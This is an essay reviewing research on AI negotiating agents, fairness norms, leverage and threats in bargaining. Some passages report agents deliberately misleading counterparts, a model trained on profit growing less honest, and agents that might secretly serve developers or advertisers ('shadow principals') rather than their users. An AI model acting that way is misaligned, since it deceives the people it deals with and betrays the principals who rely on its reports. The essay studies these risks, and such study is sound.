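Delegates that can't agree on what is fair could still agree to do less damage when they fail. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Suppose the firm's delegate would foul the water if the talks failed. The delegates could agree to make the same demands but leave the water alone if those demands were incompatible. They would still disagree about 50–50 and 55–45, but both sides would do better after a failure. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni,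 Clifton and Macé, 2025), under certain conditions each party will choose to use an improvement that leaves it no worse off than if it had conceded fully to the other's demand. Here that means at least 50 for the firm and at least 45 for the village. The main danger is that less harmful failure may tempt both sides to demand more, so a delegate might agree only if it could confirm that the agreement hadn't raised the other side's demands.

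## How do AI negotiators treat fairness and leverage now?

Stastny and colleagues trained their agents only on a few small games. Most AI negotiators that companies now deploy run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses such agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. An agent of this kind usually works from instructions and a description of the situation rather than a bargaining formula, and its training shapes the rest, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it does with a strong or weak position.

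### Do agents with better fallbacks get better deals?

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house, with each model playing both buyer and seller 100 times. The buyer would pay at most $235,000 and the seller would accept no less than $225,000. People who had negotiated the same sale in an earlier study typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain. The median price was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Many of the sellers revealed their lowest price early, despite instructions not to.

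The researchers then gave one side either a strong position (a good alternative and little time pressure) or a weak one (a poor alternative and a lot of time pressure). The table shows the median price in thousands of dollars when the other side was neutral.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
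| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

In Nash's model, strong sellers get higher prices than weak ones and strong buyers pay less. Only GPT-4.1-mini followed this pattern, and only for buyers. With o4-mini, a weak seller got $8,700 more than a strong one. Removing the details about the house and comparable sales had a larger effect than most changes in power, and cut the weak o4-mini seller's price from $235,000 to $225,000.

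Ignoring leverage didn't make these agents fair. GPT-4o-mini treated strong and weak sellers alike, but the buyer took everything in both cases. There is a reasonable argument for ignoring a fallback that is worth less than the deal. If the agents had been following it, however, prices would have been near the middle, and they clustered at the two ends.

An agent can still treat its own fallback as a minimum. In Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups that needed a unanimous vote to change anything, and one representative made the only offer. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first instead offered a plan worth 77, 33 and 71, the second vetoed it, and everyone got the fallback. Across 120 votes, representatives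 rejected all 83 offers that left their own group below its fallback, and all three approved each of the 37 offers that helped everyone.

As proposers, the same models took little account of other groups' fallbacks. Two of the four available plans helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them half the time, but the model did so in only 6 of 60 games. That rose to 31 when the display also listed how many groups would gain under each plan, which the model could have calculated from the payoffs it already had.

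In Ali's earlier games with GPT-4.1, the veto protected the weakest group. When a plan needed only two of three votes, 15 of 24 final offers passed, and all 15 left some group with less than its fallback. When a plan needed all three votes, two of 24 passed, and both helped everyone. A village has the same protection if the firm needs its signature, but not if its neighbours can outvote it.

### Leverage that comes as a number

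Agents respond much more to leverage when it is built into the calculation of their payoffs. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who knew how much demand to expect negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. Each further round shrank both sides' profits by stated factors, so the side that lost less by waiting had more leverage. These factors accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the two sides divided the gains.

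The buyer's share also varied by model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models. All of them faced the same bargaining problem, so the terms a principal gets may depend on which company built its delegate.

A prompt can also give a delegate leverage that its principal doesn't have. A firm that loses a lot from delay can tell its delegate that it loses little, and the delegate will bargain as a more patient party would. Liang and Xu present this as a free choice that can raise the firm's profit, though the best setting depends on the model and the role. Misstating the loss from delay works much like overstating a fallback. In the experiment, however, both agents knew how much each side was said to lose from delay, and a real counterpart might not believe such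 a claim.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) comes closer to testing an equal split of the surplus. Its agents traded cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each agent had a limit price representing what it could get on the open market. Both agents named a price in each of up to six rounds, and they traded at the midpoint once the bid met or exceeded the asking price. Each model bargained with itself 80 times in each condition. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus.

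| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Each knows only its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

The averages in the first column look like Nash's solution, with the limit prices as fallbacks, but they can't show that the agents split the surplus evenly in each deal. The sellers' limits were spread as far below a central price as the buyers' limits were above it, so agents that traded at that price whatever their limits would also average an even split.

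In the next two columns, the side that knew more got less with every model, contrary to the usual theory that it gets more. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened with demands beyond it in about two thirds of trials, while informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more. Informed agents also tried to mislead, but this didn't get them better prices. A GPT-5.2 judge rated their honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

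This clumsiness protects the weaker side, but the protection may not last. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit, it got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, the agents bargained aggressively, the outcomes favoured the seller, and the total gain was smaller than with untrained agents.

### How evenly do they divide the gains?

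*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen comparisons between language models and people, reports that in bargaining, cooperation and coordination games the models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash's predictions than people are. These are three distinct outcomes, and the review could rarely recover how much the models differed from people.

AI negotiators do less well when a deal has several parts. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested five models on AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks such as renting a flat or ordering food. The agents negotiated a price along with other terms, such as the length of a lease, without knowing each other's preferences. The price only determines how the two sides split the joint gain, but the other terms can increase that gain if the sides value them differently. Talks ran out of time in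 at most 8.2 percent of tasks, but the average deal achieved only 57 to 67 percent of the largest possible joint gain, depending on the model.

Liu and colleagues counted a deal as both fair and efficient if it was close to the Pareto frontier and the product of the two sides' shares was at least 0.20. This standard is lenient, since a fully efficient split of 72 to 28 would pass. No model met it in more than 8.9 percent of its deals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier most often, in 21.2 percent of its deals, but most of those deals were lopsided. A party that made no deal got zero, so these figures describe how agents divide gains when neither has a better fallback.

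Part of the trouble may be that an even split is harder to find when preferences are private. But Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that even agents that had accurately worked out what the other side valued didn't use that knowledge reliably, and that opening offers largely determined the final terms. A delegate that opens with an extreme demand could therefore gain an advantage unrelated to its principal's fallback or to fairness.

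Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues compared nine model variants at dividing a set of items in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They measured fairness by whether either side would have preferred the other's bundle. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of total value and fairness, and were also the hardest to exploit. A simple, rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. So a model can bargain fairly and still be hard to exploit, which is encouraging for designers of fair-minded delegates.

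More capable agents may divide gains less evenly when they face weaker ones. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. As capability increased, the joint gain grew, but stronger agents also took more from weaker ones, and play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current models. Liang and Xu's results are more mixed. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against the same seller, the buyer's share fell only from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Capability was also a poor predictor of shares between companies. Alibaba's strongest model kept just 27 percent of the gain when it sold to other companies' models.

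### Do instructions make them fairer?

In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma3-12B bargain over road space, one for driverless cars and one for human drivers. They told some agents to get as much road as possible and others to consider what both groups needed. Of 1,080 trials, 69.4 percent ended in agreement, and settings with at least one fair-minded agent generally did better than those with two aggressive ones.

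That is evidence that the instruction reduces conflict, but an agent can also reach more agreements by giving way. If the talks failed, each group got a share of the road in proportion to its traffic, but the delay made that share worth less. Oddly, the agents agreed less often when the two groups were the same size, even though an equal split would then have given each group the same share as the fallback. Equal splits weren't much of a focal point for these agents, though they may be a natural one for people.

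A principal also can't judge a delegate's fairness by its tone. Zhou and colleagues had each agent write a private note along with its public message. The two often contained identical numbers, but they expressed the same attitude in only 44.5 percent of turns. Changes with no explicit connection to fairness can also affect the outcome. When Liang and Xu limited agents to numerical offers instead of messages, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent.

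### Agents built to aim at a fairness solution

A developer can make a bargaining solution the agent's target instead of asking for fairness in words. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) trained an agent selling a used car to aim for the egalitarian solution, which gives both sides equal gains. A language model generates five plausible offers, and a search guided by a trained network chooses among them. During training, the reward is the smaller of the two sides' gains, but it turns negative if the agent gets less than its egalitarian share. The agent therefore learns to aim for an even split and to err in its own favour. In the test, the seller's limit was $12,500 and the buyer's was $13,500, so the target was $13,000. The agent's deals were more equal than those of the systems Shea and Yu compared it with.

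Shea and Yu assumed a disagreement payoff of $100 for each side, because people often turn down deals that gain them very little. Since the payoffs are equal, the target stays in the middle, and neither payoff represents a real alternative to the deal. The design also has the kind of weakness that Yudkowsky's rule is meant to avoid. On its last turn, the agent offers the car for $12,600 or accepts any better bid, to secure a deal. A buyer who knew this could wait and take $900 of the $1,000 gain.

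*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) steers a model towards the Nash solution. The model generates a pair of payoffs rather than negotiating one. It works step by step, the way some AI systems generate images, and in the last steps a correction pushes the pair towards a larger product of gains and away from anything below either side's disagreement payoff. Every pair it generated met those minimums. It reached 99.45 percent of the efficiency of the Nash solution on artificial problems, but 88.67 and 54.24 percent on two collections of human negotiations.

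Steering a system towards a bargaining solution does not settle who chooses the disagreement points, which are part of the input. If someone entered the payoffs that would follow the firm's threat to foul the water, an accurate system would return about 82.5 to 17.5 and still meet its own standard of fairness.

Even a procedure with good theoretical properties may not produce the intended behaviour. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 auctions with each of two models, in which a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. One model did so every time, while the other bid close to that value but matched it in only 3.3 percent of auctions.

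### How do people bargain with an AI opponent?

Many delegates will bargain with people rather than other delegates. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 participants in Osaka divide 100 points with each other or with GPT-5.4. The two sides took turns making offers, up to three in total. After each refusal, the first proposer's points kept 60 percent of their value and the other side's only 40 percent, which made the first proposer stronger. If all three offers failed, both got nothing. Two purely selfish players would settle at once, with the weaker side getting 16.

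| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI opponent whose earnings may go to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers by people | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered less to an AI than to a person, and linking the AI's earnings to a person didn't significantly change that. But the link made people much more willing to accept an unequal offer from the AI. Fu and colleagues think this is because rejecting the offer also hurts the person who is linked to it. That would benefit a firm whose delegate makes low offers in the name of its employees or shareholders.

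Another possible explanation is that some participants accepted low offers because they thought they might be paid for the AI's points. Participants learned only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings. In fact, each had an even chance of being paid what an AI in the same role had earned against somebody else.

GPT-5.4 was neither selfish nor even-handed. It opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games, far more than the 16 that selfish play requires. When it was the weaker side and rejected an offer, it proposed giving the stronger side 58 or 59 points on average, close to the 60 that is optimal for a selfish player at that stage. It therefore accounted for the other side's strength when making counteroffers but not when rejecting offers. In 40 of 41 cases, it had turned down more than its counteroffer could earn it after the loss from delay.

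### Threats and unequal principals

In most of these experiments, the researchers fixed what each side would get without a deal, and the agents couldn't change it. Zhou and colleagues' driving agents could make threats in their messages, and the researchers had a category for them, but traffic density alone determined the fallback. Ali's representatives could veto a plan or, under majority rule, outvote a group, but they couldn't change what anyone would get if the vote failed. Such designs test how agents divide gains from a given fallback, but not whether they would worsen that fallback to get more.

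If both sides get nothing without a deal, splitting the surplus equally is the same as splitting the whole equally, so an offer of half doesn't show which rule an agent follows. Once the firm can make 40 elsewhere and the village 10, the same agent might offer the village 35 out of 100 if it splits the surplus, or 50 if it splits the whole.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) brings threats into a negotiation. A surrogate goal is something extra that a developer makes a delegate care about, so that opponents will threaten it instead of what the principal values. In one test prompt, an airport's chief of operations negotiates landing fees with an airline. Versions of this prompt vary the kind of threat, how obvious it is and how aggressive the airline sounds. Because the script supplies the threat, the test examines how a delegate responds to threats,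 and a delegate that handles them well might still make them.

A more direct test would give two agents the case of the firm and the village twice, once with the firm able to foul the water and once without that option. Agents that bargain from the threat point would give the firm more when it had the option, while agents that discount threats or split the whole equally would agree on the same terms both times. The researchers could then tell the firm's agent to get as much as possible and record how often it carried out the threat when the talks failed.

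In nearly all the studies above, researchers wrote the delegates' instructions in place of real principals, and nobody stood to lose a home or a business. Liang and Xu describe an exception, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which agents built on Claude traded employees' real belongings with no human approving each step. More capable agents sold for more and bought for less. The owners were colleagues trading household items, so the inequality was between their agents. When a large firm bargains with a village, inequality between the principals and inequality between their delegates could favour the same side, because the firm can pay for a better model, test hundreds of prompts, and train its delegate on profit as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did.

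## Why might principals refuse a fair-minded delegate?

Suppose the firm and the village can each choose between a loyal delegate and a fair-minded one that splits the whole equally. With two loyal delegates, the firm gets 65 units and the village gets 35. With two fair-minded delegates, each gets 50, so the firm gets 15 units less.

The firm would still lose its 15 units if it agreed to use a fair-minded delegate only on the condition that the village did too, because the loss occurs precisely when both sides adopt. The condition would protect the firm from a village that exploited its restraint, but not from this loss.

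The firm might still agree if ordinary bargaining often failed. If talks fail with probability q and leave the two sides with their fallbacks of 40 and 10, the firm expects

65 − 25q

from ordinary bargaining. A certain 50 is better only if q is above 60 percent. The table gives the same threshold for a firm that threatens to foul the water and does so if the talks fail.

| Ordinary terms (firm to village) | Failure rate above which the firm prefers a certain 50 |
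| --- | --- |
| 65 to 35 | 60% |
| 82.5 to 17.5, under the threat | 68% |
| 82.5 to 17.5, after spending 10 to prepare the threat | 47% |

Talks between AI negotiators rarely fail that often. Even Zhou and colleagues' driving agents reached agreement in more than two thirds of their trials. A lower failure rate can justify only a smaller concession. If a fifth of ordinary talks failed, the firm would expect 60, so it might accept a norm under which it reliably got 61 and the village 39. The village can't pay the firm to concede more, because any payment large enough to satisfy the firm would return what the village had gained from the norm.

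### Restraint that pays both sides

A lawyer's restraint can serve the client. In *Disputing Through Agents*, Gilson and Mnookin (1994) imagine two people, Able and Baker, in court over $100. Each can disclose everything relevant or hide what is unfavorable, which forces the other to spend $15 to uncover some of it. If both are open, the judge gives each of them $50. If both hide information, the judge still gives each $50, but each has spent $15 and keeps only $35. If only one hides information, that person gets $70 and the other ends up with $15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by hiding whatever the other does, but both do better if both are open than if both hide.

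Able and Baker can escape this problem by hiring lawyers with a reputation for cooperation, provided that they must reveal their choice of lawyer before the case begins, can switch at no cost if the other side has hired a combative lawyer, and cannot switch later. Each then loses nothing by starting with a cooperative lawyer. Gilson and Mnookin think real lawsuits come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The lawyer's name appears on the first document filed, and a client can change lawyers cheaply at that stage but would later have to pay a new lawyer to learn the whole case.

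Conditional adoption works for Able and Baker because fighting costs them money without changing how the judge divides the $100. Suppose the merits favored Able by 65 to 35. Cooperation would leave them with $65 and $35, and fighting would leave them with $50 and $20, so by cooperating Able would keep its whole advantage over Baker and save $15. A delegate that split everything equally would remove that advantage, leaving Able with $50.

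Preparing threats can be wasteful in the same way as hiding evidence. Suppose two equally strong firms are dividing 100 units, and each can spend 10 units to prepare a threat that would move 17.5 units in its favor. If both do so, the threats cancel out and each firm ends up with 40 units instead of 50. If only one does, it ends up with 57.5 and the other with 32.5. Each firm would be willing to use a delegate that ignored threats if the other did too.

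*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies this saving in a more general model. Two parties claim the same land, and each divides its resources between producing goods and building "guns", which can also stand for legal costs or lobbying. Guns improve what a party would get from a conflict but leave less for production. The parties know in advance which of three rules will divide the land: the egalitarian solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, or equal sacrifice, which makes each side give up the same amount from its best case. Identical parties get half the land under any of these rules, so the rule affects only how much they waste. They build the most guns under the egalitarian rule and the fewest under equal sacrifice, which depends least directly on the threat point. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds the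 possibility of trade and finds that if the gains from trade are large enough, either equal sacrifice or an equal division of the surplus can let the parties stop arming altogether, while Nash's rule always leaves some arming.

This is encouraging for delegates that serve similar principals. But when Anbarci and colleagues simulated very unequal parties, sometimes no rule was best for both. The firm and the village are in that position. The firm would prepare its threat to the water only if doing so were profitable, so a norm against threats saves it money only if the village would otherwise have prepared threats too. Equal sacrifice wouldn't help the village, because with free transfers it gives the same 82.5 to 17.5 split as Nash's rule.

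### Loyalty and competition

The firm's owners might approve of fairness and still object to a delegate that gives away their money. Human agents normally owe their principals loyalty, although a principal who knows the facts can agree to less loyalty. American law has traditionally treated a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so a duty of loyalty would more naturally fall on the company that supplies the delegate. A supplier that told the firm plainly how the delegate divides gains would be in a much better position than one that advertised it as a tireless advocate.

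Lawyers can also be accused of disloyalty for cooperating with the other side. The Sedona Conference's *The Case for Cooperation* argues that such cooperation doesn't conflict with zealous advocacy and "is not capitulation". But the cooperation it covers is candor in exchanging electronic documents, which saves both clients money. The same argument is harder to make for a delegate that accepts 50 when it could have had 65.

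A principal who consents at the start may later change their mind. A client who hired a cooperative lawyer may order that lawyer to turn aggressive halfway through the case. Gilson and Mnookin found that the professional rules of the time mostly favored the client and made it difficult for the lawyer to withdraw. One lawyer given such an order said "en garde" to opposing counsel, which protected the lawyer's reputation but arguably broke the duty to keep the client's confidences. Gilson and Mnookin suggest that clients should be able to agree in advance that the lawyer may withdraw instead of turning aggressive. They think this gives clients more control, because clients who can't bind themselves can't credibly promise to cooperate.

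A firm could likewise sign terms that stop it from overriding its delegate during a negotiation. It would have a reason to sign if it were in Able's position, but not if it would lose 15 units by signing. AI delegates may also be much easier to replace than lawyers, because a new lawyer needs weeks or months to learn a case, while a new delegate might read the file in seconds. Krier expects the cost of switching between providers to approach zero and welcomes this as protection against agents that exploit their users. But a firm could then also drop a fair-minded delegate midway without the expense that keeps clients from changing lawyers, so something else would have to bind it to its promise to use one.

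Krier accepts that providers may set their own rules for their agents, but expects users to leave if they find the rules too restrictive. A firm would pay up to 15 units a deal to escape the equal split. Lawyers have felt similar pressure. Gilson and Mnookin recall that the chairman of a prestigious New York firm, answering complaints about its tactics, said that "clients like a law firm that's aggressive". Almost two decades later, Marcus (2013) wrote in *Cooperation and Litigation* that American litigators might be more adversarial than ever, and that some people partly blamed clients.

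Competition could also break up a group of principals who had agreed to be fair to each other. Suppose three companies, with fallbacks of 40, 25 and 10, deal equally often with one another over projects worth 100. The strongest averages 61.25 from ordinary bargaining, so it leaves any group that splits projects equally, which would give it 50. The middle company averages 50 either way, because an equal split gains it 7.5 against the strongest and loses it 7.5 against the weakest. Once the strongest has left, the middle company faces only the loss, so it leaves too, and the weakest has no partner for an equal split.

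Principals may also suspect that a delegate is being generous for reasons other than fairness. Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* of "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose interests an agent may serve while its user believes it is working only for them. If the firm's delegate comes back with 55 and explains that the village had a claim to the stream, the firm will struggle to tell whether the delegate weighed the claim honestly or favoured the village because its developer wanted the village's business. An equal split is easier to check, so it leaves less room for this suspicion.

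### Why the village might refuse too

The village gains 15 units if both sides use fair-minded delegates, but it can lose 15 if only the village uses one. Suppose the firm has committed itself to claiming 65, and the village's delegate follows Yudkowsky's rule of refusing often enough to make that claim unprofitable. If the fallbacks are 40 for the firm and 10 for the village, the delegate can accept only about 40 percent of the time, so the village expects 20 units instead of 35. A village that isn't sure the firm will learn of the rule before committing itself may prefer a delegate that takes the 35.

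A norm against threats can also take away the village's own leverage. Suppose the villagers and their neighbors can boycott the firm's other products if there is no deal. The firm would lose 30 units from the boycott, and the village would lose 5.

| Threats that delegates may use | Fallbacks (firm, village) | Firm gets | Village gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40, 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Fouling the water | 35, −30 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
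| Boycott | 10, 5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| Both | 5, −35 | 70 | 30 |

If both sides would otherwise make threats, the village gains 5 units from a ban that covers both. But if the law already punishes anyone who fouls the water and leaves people free to shop elsewhere, the village loses 12.5 units from the same ban and the firm loses nothing. Workers would have a similar complaint about a delegate that refused to mention a strike, since the ability to stop work together is often most of their bargaining power. A large employer can lawfully move production elsewhere and may not describe that as a threat.

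Krier's proposal for protecting poor neighborhoods depends on an ultimatum. The residents' agents would form a coalition, which Krier compares to a union, and declare one collective price non-negotiable. They would be committing to refuse any lower offer, even some that would leave the residents better off than no deal, so a delegate trained to avoid ultimatums couldn't take part.

A designer could allow boycotts and strikes but forbid pollution. That requires judging which kinds of pressure are legitimate, and the village may judge differently. It may also disagree about what is owed. If the firm took the village's stream and has never paid for the lost harvests, the village may think it deserves the 60 units it would get if the delegates counted those losses as a debt. A delegate that stops at 50 because its designer believes in equal splits has then given up 10 of the village's units.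 Some villagers may think the land should not have a price at all.

### What people choose

Experiments on delegation suggest that many people would rather keep control even when nobody asks them to be fair. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Each player had different private values for the colors, so trades could benefit both sides. Everyone played one game with each of three AI assistants: an Advisor that suggested moves, a Coach that commented on the player's own plans, and a Delegate that acted without asking. All three used the same language model and tried to increase the player's earnings.

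When participants were asked which they would choose for another game, 44 percent picked the Advisor, 19 percent the Delegate, 15 percent the Coach and 21 percent none of them. One participant liked the Advisor because "I still have full control". Actual use differed less, with 72 percent using the AI for at least one proposal in the Advisor game and 65 percent in the Delegate game.

Zhu and colleagues argue that people preferred the wrong tool, because only access to the Delegate raised the groups' total gains. That evidence is weak, since the groups without AI came from an earlier study and the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing three tools (adjusted p = 0.10). Their explanation is more useful here. Participants often changed or ignored the Advisor's suggestions and went back to cautious trades, and the earlier study had traced people's poor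 results partly to a fairness norm of swapping chips one for one. Some people who insist on control may therefore use it to make a deal look more even rather than to get more for themselves.

People also seem to give an agent slightly fairer instructions than they follow themselves. In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) gave 194 Americans 20 lottery tickets each to share with someone else. Those who programmed an agent to make the offer gave away 7.09 tickets on average, and those who made it directly offered 6.33. But people offered less to an agent that represented someone else (6.29) than to a person (7.13). If both effects operate when two delegates meet, they roughly cancel.

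The extra generosity was about 4 percent of the total, far less than the 15 percent the firm would have to give up. People also still offered less when they had more power. The average offer was 8.27 tickets in the half of the games that were ultimatum games, and 5.15 in the rest, where the proposer lost nothing if the offer was rejected. The drop was not significantly different for people who used an agent.

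A later paper, *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), again found that people showed more regard for others when they programmed an agent. It suggests that writing instructions makes people think about many situations at once and look for a consistent rule, which social norms supply. But earlier studies had mixed results, and in one negotiation experiment people were more demanding through an agent than in person. A company whose lawyers and sales managers write its delegate's instructions may behave more like those negotiators than like someone sharing lottery tickets.

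People may also approve of a fair machine without wanting to own one. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon et al., 2016) reported that most people approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. They wanted others to buy such cars but preferred to own one that protected its passengers. They were also reluctant to have the government require the impartial kind. Principals might likewise approve of fair-minded delegates but buy loyal ones. The firm has even less reason than a car buyer to accept an impartial rule, because it will never be in the village's position. Nearly everyone who rides in a car is sometimes a pedestrian, so a common rule could make all of them safer.

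### Who could evade a common rule?

If principals won't choose fair-minded delegates, a government could require them. This would stop firms from switching to a more aggressive provider, at least for delegates the government could inspect. A firm could still send a human negotiator or use a delegate that runs abroad. It could also comply but change its fallback. Under an equal split with the walk-away limit, a firm that spent 8 units to raise the value of its other site from 40 to 60 would get 60 from the deal, or 52 after expenses. Its delegate would have followed the rule, but the firm would have spent the money on a site it didn't plan to use. A narrower law against particular threats would be easier to enforce, because courts already deal with extortion and pollution, but an executive could still make the threat in person without involving the delegate.

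A platform that hosts negotiations can control which delegates take part. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of delegate as a game that principals play before their delegates meet. In their example, two parties negotiate a contract, and each chooses between a costly model and a cheap one. The second can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which increases its bargaining power. Without intervention, both choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party is slightly worse off, so it has a reason to look up the prices elsewhere or leave the platform. Such departures would matter to a platform that depends on large firms for its income if those firms were the ones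 leaving.

A mediator can sometimes change what people choose by promising a payment it never has to make. In another example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two parties each choose a format for their agents' messages. They get 5 and 3 if both use ordinary language, 3 and 5 if both use a structured format, and −2 each if the formats don't match. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to whichever party uses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Both then choose ordinary language, and the mediator pays nothing. This works because neither party wants to change once both use the same format. The firm, however, does want to go back to ordinary bargaining, so a mediator would have to actually pay it 15 units a deal or be able to fine it that much.

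The mediator could also toss a coin between the two formats, which would give each party 4 on average. This would help principals who had already accepted fair-minded delegates but disagreed about the norm. A coin toss between 50–50 and 55–45 would give the firm 52.5 on average, and neither side would gain by ignoring the result if that meant losing the deal.

Two principals could go further and share a single delegate. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that they will do so only if the shared system is attractive enough to each of them, and will otherwise use separate, competing systems. The firm would therefore want about 65 from a shared delegate too. Critch also identifies a way to make sharing more attractive when the parties disagree about the future. An efficient shared system must then give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs prove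 more accurate, and each may expect to be that party. Suppose the firm puts the chance of a property boom at 80 percent and the village puts it at 20 percent. A contract that gives the firm 75 in a boom and 45 otherwise is worth 69 to the firm and 49 to the village, each by its own estimate. Both prefer it to a fixed split of 65 and 35, although one of them will end up with less than that split would have given it.

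Model developers could build a norm into every delegate they sell. Torges compares agreement among developers to the choice between two concerts, where nobody gains by going alone. If one developer is clearly ahead and has settled on a norm, the others do best to adopt it. But this agreement would be less stable than the comparison suggests, because a developer could gain by departing from the norm and selling loyal delegates to strong firms, as long as enough villages were willing to accept 35.

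Customers could also undo the norm. Krier notes that many businesses can already modify and retrain models. Stocker and Lehr expect users with more skill, data and money to be better able to customize their agents, while others rely on the standard product. The firm could retrain its delegate or give it a false fallback of 60, while the village used the version the maker shipped. The norm would then mainly restrain the weaker parties it was meant to protect. Outside checks on the delegates would help only if the firm had to submit to them.

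Principals who do not know how strong they will be might join a common scheme early, but the scheme would then have to keep those that turned out to be strong. A firm that expected ten more deals as the stronger side would gain 150 units by going back to ordinary terms, so an exit fee would have to exceed that to deter it. Even then, the firm's owners could bargain through a new company that had never joined.
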